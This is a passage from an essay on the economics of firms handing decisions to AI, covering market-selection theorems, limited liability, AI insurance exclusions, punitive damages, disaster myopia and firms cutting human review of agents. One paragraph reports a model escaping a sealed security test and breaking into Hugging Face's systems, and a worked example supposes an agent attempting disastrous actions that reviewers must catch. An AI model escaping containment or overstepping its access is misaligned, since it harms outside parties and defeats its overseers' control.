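Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 2 percent a year. A realist knows this, while an optimist puts it at 0.1 percent and so sells the realist cheap insurance. In the standard example, where both have logarithmic preferences and equal patience, the optimist's wealth relative to the realist's changes as follows:

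- In a quiet year, it rises by 1.9 percent.
- In a disaster year, it falls by 95 percent.

Over the very long run, the optimist's wealth relative to the realist's halves about every 17 years. But there is a 67 percent chance that the first 20 years pass without a catastrophe, in which case the optimist's relative wealth rises by 47 percent. The investors who earned around 55 percent in 2023 and 2024 by backing AI-exposed companies with weak risk management may have been in the same position as the optimist during those first 20 years.

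An optimist can outlast a realist by saving more. If the optimist reinvests 97 percent of his wealth each year and the realist only 92 percent, the extra saving outweighs the optimist's error, and the realist is eventually driven out.

The theorem also depends on the realist being able to buy the insurance, and for most AI failures nobody sells it in the form the theorem requires. An investor can short a listed company's shares, but the payoff also depends on everything else that happens to the company. Investors can't short most private firms.

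Blume and Easley show that selection can fail when such markets are missing. Their later survey describes one way this happens: optimists bid up the price of an asset, and realists sensibly respond by saving less, which then eliminates them. Coury and Sciubba go further and construct cases in which a mistaken investor survives and continues to influence prices despite being less patient than an accurate one.

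### How too much risk can win

Some investors do well because they misjudge risk. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models traders who misjudge how much returns vary. Some of these traders take excessive risk and consume more than rational investors do. They can still earn higher average returns, and they will almost certainly end up with a large share of all wealth.

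In the coin example, a gambler who underestimates the danger can end up richer than one who judges it correctly. Suppose both dislike risk equally. The one who judges the danger correctly stakes 10 percent of his money on each bet, and it grows at 1.5 percent a bet. The other stakes 25 percent, more than she would accept if she understood the odds, and her money grows at 1.9 percent. The error helps only if it is modest. A third gambler who stakes half eventually loses nearly everything.

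This result's weak point is its assumption that the mistaken traders do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that such traders are not really trading with the rational ones. If mistaken traders dominated, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might exploit that. The assumption is reasonable for firms while few of them are reckless. Once most of an industry has dropped its reviewers, competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers, leaving little extra profit to compensate for the risk.

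Well-informed investors can also lose to lucky ones if enough people are guessing. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) models a group of well-informed investors facing an unlimited number of uninformed ones, each with a different fixed belief. All the uninformed investors are wrong about how the world works, but some of them always turn out to have guessed almost exactly how often each event would occur. These few grow so rich that the informed group vanishes. The result requires very varied beliefs and investors who are not too averse to risk. Prices still become accurate, so an outsider who looked only at prices would think that the informed investors had won.

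### Firms that are certain to fail

The theorem most relevant to firms contradicts Friedman. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) show that a profit-maximising firm is certain to fail in finite time, while firms with other aims may last forever.

In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate from moment to moment. Its owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve, and the firm goes bankrupt when the reserve reaches zero. Maximising profit means maximising the expected value of all payouts, with later ones counting for less.

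An extra dollar in reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but each one helps less than the last. Above a certain level, the owner does better to pay out the excess than to keep it. Because the reserve never rises past that level, a long enough run of losses can always wipe it out, and given unlimited time, such a run will happen. The proof requires that every available strategy carries some risk and that returns on extra capital diminish.

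Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If investors discount the future at 5 percent a year, the model's formulas give a maximum reserve of about $84 million and an average life of about 120 years, starting from a full reserve. If the same firm has less patient investors, who discount at 10 percent, the maximum reserve falls to $57 million and the average life to about 28 years.

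Now suppose the owner pays out a fixed amount each year that is less than average earnings. The firm's chance of surviving forever is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

where $m$ is average earnings, $w$ is the payout, $y$ is the starting reserve and $s$ is the variance of earnings. With $84 million in reserve and a payout of $8 million a year, the chance is 57 percent. At the 5 percent discount rate, the expected payouts are worth about $134 million, compared with $200 million under the profit-maximising policy. The owner gives up a third of the firm's value for a good chance of permanent survival.

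Investors may still fund such a firm, since they put in $84 million and get payouts worth $134 million. Dutta and Radner show that the more productive firms have this kind of slack if potential returns vary enough between firms, or if starting a firm requires no unrecoverable investment. If some owners use the slack to survive, nearly all firms left after a long time will be ones that did not maximise profit.

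This seems to favour the reply from disaster, because the greediest firms fail and more careful ones remain. But the theorem covers only the number of firms, not their wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that put survival first come to outnumber profit maximisers, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. In an industry like that, reckless firms could still make most of the decisions even if many firms were cautious.

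Losses in the model also arrive gradually, whereas automation tends to ruin firms suddenly. HanMag Securities lost more than twice its equity in 143 seconds, and a reserve large enough for a few bad years would not have saved it. To survive such a loss, a firm needs a limit on what its software can do as well as a larger reserve.

In the model, a profit-maximising owner avoids risk when the firm is close to bankruptcy and accepts more as its reserve grows. When the reserve is largest, the owner chooses the strategy with the highest average earnings, even if those earnings are very volatile. If managers treat oversight the same way, the best-funded companies will be the most willing to drop it.

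### Surviving for 69 years

Proving that a firm will eventually fail does not establish how long it can dominate first. A firm with a 1 percent yearly chance of ruin is certain to fail eventually, but it has about an even chance of lasting 69 years (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). If it survives that long and delegating lets it grow 5 percent a year faster than a cautious rival that started at the same size, it will be about 29 times as large as that rival (1.05⁶⁹ ≈ 29).

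Suppose delegating firms start with a tenth of the market. After 69 years half of them are gone, but the survivors have grown so much that the group has about 62 percent. The failures have been frequent enough for everyone to know about them, but they have not stopped delegating firms from gaining most of the market.

With a growth advantage of only 1 percent, the group's extra growth roughly offsets its failures, and its market share hardly changes. Most estimates of firms' current gains from AI are around this level or lower, so a 1 percent yearly risk of ruin could restrain delegation today, but it would not if the gains grew to 5 percent.

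A cautious firm with a 0.1 percent chance of ruin each year is also certain to fail eventually, but it has an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years. The certainty of eventual ruin is therefore of little help in predicting which firms will lead an industry in 2050 or 2100.

### From traders to firms

The theorems about investors assume a fixed set of participants, so nobody replaces a reckless investor who loses her money. Industries, however, have a steady supply of new firms. If 1 percent of the reckless firms are ruined each year and the same number of new reckless firms enter, the total will never fall.

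Dutta and Radner find that their result still holds when new firms can enter. They assume that the same mix of firms enters in each period. Profit maximisers fail about as fast as they enter, while the firms that will survive forever accumulate, so the profit maximisers' share of all firms falls towards zero. The result holds only because the long-lived firms never change their policy. A real company can keep careful human oversight for thirty years and lose it under the next chief executive.

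Firms also imitate each other, whereas the investors in these models may learn from events but do not copy whoever is richest. Alchian considered imitation the economic counterpart of heredity. It can easily spread a practice faster than bankruptcy removes it. If 5 percent of cautious firms copy their reckless rivals each year while 1 percent of the reckless ones fail, delegation will spread until few cautious firms are left, even if both kinds of firm grow at the same rate.

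Fast copying would also leave cautious firms less slack. In Dutta and Radner's model, competition forces every firm to maximise profit only if anybody can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Any delay leaves firms some room to pursue aims other than profit. AI could shorten the delay, because competitors can rent the same model from the same supplier on the same day.

Firms can also hurt one another in ways that the investors in these theorems cannot. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may outlast profit-maximising rivals by harming them more than itself. For example, a company might automate without checks and set its prices below the most profitable level, raising its own yearly chance of failure from 2 to 3 percent and its careful competitor's from 2 to 6 percent. The reckless company would then be more fragile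 than before, but more likely to survive than its competitor.

Even without such tactics, selection among firms may not lead to a stable result, because the profitability of each way of working depends on prices, which change as some firms grow and others shrink. In a 2002 model that Blume and Easley describe in their survey, this feedback can keep the market from stabilizing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

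For delegation, the most important difference between investors and firms is that a firm's practices can outlive it. An investor who loses all her money can no longer trade on her mistaken beliefs, so they stop affecting prices. When a firm fails, its rivals can buy its software and hire its engineers. Knight Capital lost its independence, but automated market making continued under Getco and then Virtu.

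The supplier of a faulty system may barely notice losing a customer. If 500 firms use the same AI agent and it ruins one of them each year, 490 are still using it after ten years. The supplier needs only one new customer a year to keep its sales steady.

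## Who bears the loss when automation fails

In the selection models, an investor who bets badly loses her own money, but a firm's bad bets can also impose losses on other people. If a chemical plant's control software ruins a batch, the owners bear the loss, but if the software causes the plant to release a toxic cloud, most of the loss falls on the neighbours, and the owners may never have to compensate them.

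### Harm beyond what a firm is worth

Under limited liability, victims can claim everything a company owns, but not its shareholders' houses or savings. The shareholders therefore can't lose more than the firm is worth, however much harm it does.

Suppose a firm worth $100 million can save $2 million by letting an AI system run unsupervised, but doing so creates a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. The owners can lose only the firm, so their expected loss is $1 million, which is less than the saving, and the risk is worth taking for them. On average, the owners gain $1 million and everyone else loses $99 million. This is an extreme case of the liability wedge that Catalini and colleagues describe, since the firm pays for only 1 percent of the expected harm.

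Lawyers call a firm that can't pay its damages in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to a firm's choices. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 exactly like one that costs them $30,000. In the simplest version of his model, society and the owners want to minimise different sums:

$$\text{society: } x + p(x)\,\ell \qquad\qquad \text{owners: } x + p(x)\,y$$

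Here $x$ is the cost of care, $p(x)$ is the chance of an accident with that much care, $\ell$ is the harm, and $y$ is the most the firm can lose. When $y$ is smaller than $\ell$, the owners choose too little care, and if $y$ is small enough they choose none.

The shortfall is worst for safeguards that limit the size of an accident. In the example, halving the chance of the accident is worth $50 million to society and $500,000 to the owners. Halving the harm, from $10 billion to $5 billion, is also worth $50 million to society but nothing to the owners, who lose the whole firm either way. A person who can stop a runaway system after ten minutes instead of an hour mostly reduces the size of the harm, so a firm like this has little reason to employ one.

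The legal rule also affects whether a firm buys a safeguard. Suppose a $600,000 safeguard would halve the chance of the accident. If the firm must pay for any harm it causes, the safeguard saves its owners only $500,000, so they won't buy it. If the firm must pay only when it was negligent, and a court would count the safeguard as sufficient care, buying it removes the owners' whole $1 million expected loss. Shavell shows that firms can take proper care under a negligence rule even when their assets fall short of the harm. But a court has to know what proper care is, and nobody has yet settled that for AI.

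### Losses that contracts pass on

Firms also use contracts to shift losses to customers, as CrowdStrike did by capping damages. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $200,000 a year for an AI agent and loses $5 million through the agent's mistakes could recover at most 4 percent of that loss.

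This gives customers a good reason to supervise the agents they use, but it gives the developer less reason to look for faults, which it could fix for all its customers at once. A small business may also be judgment proof, meaning it is unable to pay for the harm its agent does to others.

Some victims of automation failures have no contract with anyone responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had escaped from a sealed security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the model had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote in September.

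### Who pays for a rescue

A rescue can leave the owners much poorer or protect them completely. Suppose the $100 million firm has an accident that costs it $80 million, and it needs that much new money to stay open. If private investors buy new shares at a fair price, they get 80 percent of the firm and the old owners keep shares worth $20 million. Knight Capital's shareholders were diluted in a similar way when their rescuers took about 73 percent of the company. If the government instead gives the firm the money and asks for nothing in return, the old owners still have shares worth $100 million.

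A parent company's rescue falls somewhere in between. The subsidiary carries on as before, but the parent's shareholders lose $80 million. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it gave up on robotaxis, so its shareholders did pay for the risk, though slowly. But a parent can also abandon its subsidiary. A company worth $50 billion can limit its loss to $100 million by putting its riskiest automated business in a subsidiary worth that much. One remedy Shavell lists is to make the parent liable too.

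The American bank rescue that began in October 2008 is a well-documented example of how public money affects later behaviour. The government put about $205 billion into 707 banks and received preferred stock with a 5 percent dividend, plus rights to buy a modest number of ordinary shares. Existing shareholders kept most of their ownership. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura (2014) used the banks' applications and found that rescued banks went on to make riskier loans and move into riskier securities. The capital ratios that regulators watch improved at the same time, so the banks looked safer while their risk of default rose.

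Those banks had lost money on mortgages, not automation. A firm of Knight's size can't expect the same treatment, but an AI supplier that hospitals and payment systems depend on might. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and that firms expecting help have less reason to be careful. If only the largest firms can expect help, they can be more reckless than their smaller rivals.

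### When insurance makes firms careful

Liability insurance could make the owners pay for the harm they now ignore. Full coverage against a 1 percent yearly chance of $10 billion in harm would cost at least $100 million a year, so a firm that had to buy it would not take the risk to save $2 million. A safeguard that halved the chance of harm would cut the premium by $50 million.

The firm would never buy this policy voluntarily, because 99 percent of the premium would pay for harm that its owners could otherwise leave to the victims. Making insurance compulsory solves that problem but can remove the firm's incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, firms with compulsory full cover take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and price accordingly, but take none if insurers can't, because the insurance covers all their liability. Shavell adds in *Minimum asset requirements and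 compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such requirements may keep out firms with few assets, which is sometimes undesirable.

An insurer can fairly easily check that a trading firm has a kill switch or requires a second technician to review each release, but it will struggle to tell whether people still read an AI agent's proposed actions before approving them. Compulsory insurance might therefore strengthen automatic safeguards while doing little for human oversight, or even weakening it.

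Oil drilling in Texas is an encouraging case. Competition favoured the more careful firms, but only after a law made the others pay for their risks. The 2001 law required drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set premiums partly by each company's safety history, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

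Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded, as Allen recounts, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the attacks they were insuring against.

### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI losses only because no clause excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). Silent cover discourages caution, because a firm that dismisses its reviewers pays the same premium as one that keeps them. According to a July 2026 industry report cited by Allen, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents fell into this unpriced category.

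Insurers have started to withdraw it. In 2025 W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation may be enough to void the cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes what they remove:

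- bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from general liability policies
- "personal and advertising injury" alone
- bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and completed work

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests, according to Allen. Insurers may not use the exclusions even after approval. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Insurance Journal reported that nobody yet knew how widely the three standard exclusions would spread, and the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

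How much an insurance exclusion affects a company's caution depends on how rich the company is. A company worth $10 billion that loses its cover for a $20 million accident must pay the $20 million itself, which is a good reason to watch its AI more closely. A company worth $1 million can't pay that much. Its owners have slightly more at stake, but the victims lose most of the money the insurer would have given them.

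Dedicated AI policies replace only a little of this cover. Testudo, a specialist in generative AI liability, offers up to $9.25 million per customer, according to Atrium, one of its backers. Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million in January. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million, about a ninth of what Knight lost in 45 minutes. OpenAI has reportedly bought as much as $300 million of cover. Some of these products do reward care. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse, so it has to evaluate the system first.

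A low policy limit leads the insurer to focus on smaller accidents instead of catastrophic ones. A $50 million policy fully covers a $100 million firm against a $40 million accident but covers almost none of a $10 billion one. The insurer pays the same $50 million whether the harm is $1 billion or $10 billion, so it has no more reason than the firm's owners to care about the difference.

Insurers have practical reasons for these limits. They have few past losses to learn from, and the AI losses Allen lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. He proposes a federal backstop that would pay for catastrophic AI losses above a set level, as the government already does for terrorism. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated and expect a market to develop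 without help. A backstop could also encourage carelessness, as a bailout can. Trout notes that the terrorism programme does not try to price by risk, and cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes abroad have.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If a catastrophe would bankrupt the company that caused it, a court could make the company pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents of the same kind. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for AI companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

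Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion has a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The company could pay for only a twentieth of the catastrophe, so it would not have to cover $95 million of the $100 million in expected harm. If the same weakness also had a 2 percent chance of causing a small accident, a court could award an extra $4.75 billion in punitive damages for that accident, which would add $95 million to the company's expected costs (0.02 × $4.75 billion). The company would then have a reason to fix the weakness before either accident happened.

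The proposal depends on a small accident happening first. Weil concedes, on the site of the Institute for Law & AI, that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. He proposes setting the highest damages where preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate how much preventing the accident before it would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

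American courts might also refuse to award such sums. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident caused $10 million in damage, the award in the example would be 475 times the compensation.

Punitive damages also lose their deterrent effect once they exceed what the firm is worth. The $100 million firm from the first example would need to expect another $99 million in penalties, which is possible only if a small accident is almost certain. Weil's wider framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it for a talk, therefore includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment proof in the traditional sense, so the penalties might work best on them. Even so, no developer could pay for the worst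 catastrophes Weil has in mind.

### What owners and managers still lose

Even with limited liability, a firm's owners can lose more from an accident than its victims can collect. Suppose a firm is worth $100 million but has only $20 million of assets, with the rest of its value coming from the profits investors expect in future. If an accident closes the firm, the victims can collect only $20 million, but the owners lose all $100 million. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the fear of losing future profits can make firms more careful than society needs, provided that liability is the main threat to their survival.

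This reply is strong when the harm is about as large as the firm's value or falls mostly on the firm itself, as it did at Knight and HanMag Securities. It is much weaker in the $10 billion example, where the $100 million already includes future profits and still covers only 1% of the harm.

Managers may be more careful than owners, because investors can spread their money over many firms but a manager has only one career. Suppose the chief executive of the $100 million firm owns 2 percent of it and would lose another $5 million in future pay if it collapsed. Her expected loss from the 1 percent risk is $70,000, while her share of the $2 million saving is $40,000, so she would keep the supervisors that the owners would rather dismiss. She would dismiss them if she also received a bonus of 10 percent of the saving, or $200,000.

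Owners also have less reason to fear losing their firm as it becomes less valuable. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, firms that are more likely to fail from low profits than from liability take even less care than their limited assets alone would predict. Trout adds that studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin margins. If competition from automated rivals reduces a cautious firm's value from $100 million to $10 million, a 1 percent risk of ruin becomes an expected loss of $100,000 for its owners instead of $1 million. A saving one-tenth as large would then be enough for them to drop human oversight.

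## Whether managers take rare failures seriously

A chief executive who would lose her job over a disaster has a good reason to prevent one, but only if she believes it could happen. If her firm has run AI agents for ten years without serious trouble, she may honestly think the risk is negligible.

### Disaster myopia

In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) tried to explain why American banks had lent so much to a few foreign countries. After a debt crisis broke out in August 1982, eight of the ten largest banks disclosed loans to five troubled countries that totaled more than their equity.

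Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare and very large loss. Guttentag and Herring trace it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example, and memories fade. People also have limited attention, so once a probability seems low enough, they treat it as zero. The perceived chance of disaster therefore falls with each quiet year until managers stop thinking about it. Meanwhile, the firm takes bigger risks and becomes less able to withstand a shock.

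Foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s show how misleading a decade with few failures can be. Of about 800 issues, only two had any interruption in payments during the decade. By 1937, 84 percent of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were at least partly in default.

Competition makes the problem worse. A bank that charges borrowers extra to build a reserve against disaster loses business to banks that don't, and those banks may survive for decades. Guttentag and Herring were writing about loans, but their argument is close to the competitive-displacement argument.

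Banks also believed that they could get out in time, because they lent for short periods and could refuse to renew. One bank can do this, but a country can't repay all its lenders at once. A firm that delegates to AI may similarly assume that it can put people back in charge at the first sign of trouble. That assumption is doubtful if the firm has dismissed its reviewers, and at Knight Capital the disaster had already begun when the first sign of trouble appeared.

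Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can prove a case of disaster myopia, even after a disaster, because a bank that judged the odds correctly could still have been unlucky.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Haldane (2009) used the same idea in *Why banks failed the stress test* to explain why banks had prepared so badly. He was then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. A stress test estimates how a bank would cope with a severe shock, and the banks' tests relied too heavily on data from the calm decade before 2007. British regulators asked banks to simulate a one-in-25-year shock. The worst economic growth figure in the 25 years to 2007 was −1.4 percent, but in records going back to 1857, the average one-in-25-year figure was −3.8 percent. Haldane noted that the last three major crises had come about a decade apart, and wondered whether risk managers took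 ten years to forget a crisis.

He also heard a simpler explanation. At a meeting before the crisis, officials asked several banks why their tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run severe ones, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. Better information can help a manager who has forgotten a risk, but it won't help one who, like this banker, understands the danger and chooses not to examine it.

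### What ten quiet years teach

If each firm has a 1 percent chance of a serious automation failure each year, about 90 percent of firms will go ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

Suppose a manager initially thinks her system is equally likely to have a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophic failure or no risk at all. After ten years without a failure, she should still put the chance that it is risky at 47 percent (0.904 ÷ 1.904). Even after fifty years without one, she should put it at 38 percent.

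This assumes the system stays the same. Guttentag and Herring point out that centuries of records can give a good estimate of how often a plain floods, because the land and climate change slowly. A firm that replaces its AI model twice a year never has ten years of experience with any one system.

Experiments suggest that people give rare risks too little weight when they learn about them from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 Israeli students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others could click two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice for real money. They typically clicked only about 15 times in total.

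One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Thirty-six percent of the students who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned them by clicking. In the second group, all 12 students who had seen the 32-point loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, but only six of the 13 who had seen it at least that often did.

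The students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. Across all six pairs of gambles, the outcomes from the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 percent of final choices, while those from the first half predicted 59 percent. A manager who reasons like this will give last year's clean record more weight than an accident eight years ago.

The general finding is solid, though the effect is usually smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When one option was safe and the other risky, the average gap between people who read the odds and people who sampled them was 18.7 percentage points, according to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021). For probabilities of 5 percent or less, the gap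 was 13.3 points.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss the objection that people only appear to underweight rare events because they haven't seen enough of them. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even with almost no sampling error.

If small samples are the main problem, firms could solve much of it by pooling their records. Among 100 firms that each have an independent 1 percent yearly risk, about ten failures would occur in a decade, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. Managers who read about those failures might become too cautious, because people who are told the odds tend to overweight rare events. But warnings lose their effect with experience. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20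 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first, then switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

Managers' decisions still differ greatly from laboratory gambles. The students could lose at most 64 cents on a single choice, and large companies employ people to think about failures that haven't happened yet.

### Short horizons

A manager who estimates the risk correctly may still ignore it because she expects to leave before a failure happens. If a failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. Guttentag and Herring describe loan officers who earned bonuses on each year's results and could expect to be in another job before the loans went bad. The staff responsible for limiting risk lost influence during the boom, because their contribution to profit was hard to see. The contribution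 of people who review an AI system's decisions is also hard to see in a year when nothing goes wrong.

Pressure to meet short-term targets extends well beyond banks. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) found in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* that 78 percent of the executives they surveyed admitted to sacrificing long-term value for smoother earnings. Rajgopal writes in ISBInsight, the Indian School of Business's research magazine, that more than half of the 401 finance chiefs surveyed would rather give up a worthwhile project than miss analysts' earnings forecast.

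Suppose a company is about to miss its quarterly forecast by $2 million. It can save that much every quarter by laying off the people who check its AI, but this adds a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 billion. The layoffs save $8 million a year but add an expected loss of $10 million a year, so the company has over-delegated even from its shareholders' point of view. However, the loss will occur in only about one quarter in 400.

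Even executives who dislike surprises might take such a risk, because a small chance of disaster doesn't make earnings less smooth until the disaster happens, while the reviewers' salaries reduce profit every quarter. The survey is more than twenty years old and concerned financial reporting, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

Boards can hold back part of an executive's pay in case a decision turns out badly. This works well for failures that show up within a few years. But if a failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an executive whose pay is held back for ten years would still collect the full amount nine times out of ten.

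### Normalization of deviance

Managers can also get used to warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. They found more damage after later flights, and each safe return made it seem more normal. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a joint failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

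Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". When a departure from the standard causes no harm, it becomes the new standard, and people judge the next departure against it. Vaughan stressed that the engineers and managers were mostly following the rules and believed they were acting safely. Disaster myopia grows when nothing goes wrong for a long time, but at NASA the seals kept getting damaged, and the engineers came to see the damage as evidence of how much the seals could take.

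Guttentag and Herring recount that the Medici bank strictly prohibited its branches from lending to monarchs in the fifteenth century, then began to make exceptions. It eventually lent heavily to Edward IV of England and Charles the Bold of Burgundy, whose defaults contributed to its decline.

A firm could abandon human review in the same way. Suppose an AI agent has a 10 percent chance each year of attempting something disastrous, and reviewers catch 95 percent of the attempts they see. If they review everything, the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent a year. The firm then cuts review to half of the agent's actions, to a quarter the next year, and to none the year after:

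| Share of actions reviewed | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| A quarter | 7.6% |
| None | 10% |

The first cut makes a disaster more than ten times as likely, but about 95 percent of the time the following year passes without one, so the next cut looks safe. About 79 percent of firms would get through all three years of cuts without a disaster.

Small failures can therefore make managers either more or less careful. South Korean brokers had about eight system errors a year each, which might keep their managers alert to the danger of a large one or teach them that errors cost little and are survivable.

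### AI agents that choose strategy

Firms could ask AI systems to judge these risks instead, since software has no bonus to protect and doesn't forget an accident because it happened long ago. A 2026 paper in the journal Strategy Science, *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. It models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model:

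1. The agent has a list of business models it could use and a list of outcomes it can record.
2. It forecasts the outcomes of each business model and picks the one with the highest expected value over a fixed number of periods.
3. It sees what happens under the business model it picked, but not what would have happened under the others.
4. It updates its forecasts and chooses again.

The paper proves that the agents eventually forecast the results of their own choices almost perfectly. However, their forecasts for options they have never tried can stay wrong forever. In one example, two firms each settle on a low output that earns them 1,013 per period, before random noise. Either firm could earn 1,125 by producing more if the other kept its output the same. But each firm's agent expects to earn only 778 that way, so it never tries it and its forecast is never corrected.

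The paper is about missed opportunities, but its logic also applies to rare failures. An agent that has dropped human review gets no evidence of how the firm would have done had it kept review. Likewise, an agent that starts out with human review might keep it indefinitely because it never learns that it could do without it.

The proof also puts no limit on how long forecasts may take to become accurate. A failure with a 1 percent yearly chance takes a century on average to happen once. Until it happens, an agent unsure whether the risk is 1 percent or zero will slowly come to favour zero, as a sensible manager would. The firms in the model can learn from a disaster because they never go bankrupt, but HanMag Securities went bankrupt after its failure.

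An agent also can't forecast an outcome that isn't on its list, and in the model it adds an outcome only after it has happened. People can add a danger beforehand, but according to the paper, managers have less reason to change the system when it is making good money. For a firm worth $100 million that discounts the future at about 10 percent a year and needs two years to settle down after a change, the delay alone costs about $17 million.

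Real AI systems may do better than these agents, which learn only from their own firm's history. A language model may have been trained on accounts of Knight Capital and many other disasters before it makes its first decision. It might still give them too little weight after years of good results.

### Caution after a disaster

The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that people can also take rare failures too seriously, especially just after one. Haldane cites a survey of 500 risk managers from October 2008, during the financial crisis, in which 92 percent said they intended to review their practices.

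This caution often fades. Haldane compares it to that of drivers who slow down after seeing an accident and speed up again later. Suppose disasters strike an industry at random, once every 20 years on average, and each one makes firms careful for five years. About 78 percent of disasters would then happen after firms had relaxed.

A bad experience can also lead to lasting preparation. South Korea handled an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS badly in 2015, and Hertwig and Wulff cite observers who credit that experience for the country's quick response to COVID-19 five years later. A firm can similarly write a second technician's check into its release procedure, so that the check can remain after the people who remember the reason for it have left. Written rules also erode, though, as the Medici's exceptions show.

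Some firms have been careful before having a disaster of their own. In *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024) considered the dangers that could arise if trading firms let powerful but unpredictable deep learning systems choose and carry out trades. Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said he was not seeing these dangers in the market at the time. He thought trading firms were "being rightly cautious", because unpredictable systems threatened their own performance as well as financial stability. As he understood it, firms used deep learning to find trading signals, then acted on them with simpler, more predictable algorithms.

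Hall spoke in May 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that trading firms may no longer be as careful. He also expected investors' money to move to whichever traders performed best. If self-learning systems did better during a long calm period, human traders would run out of capital and leave the market, however well they understood the risk.

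## Failures that strike all competitors at once

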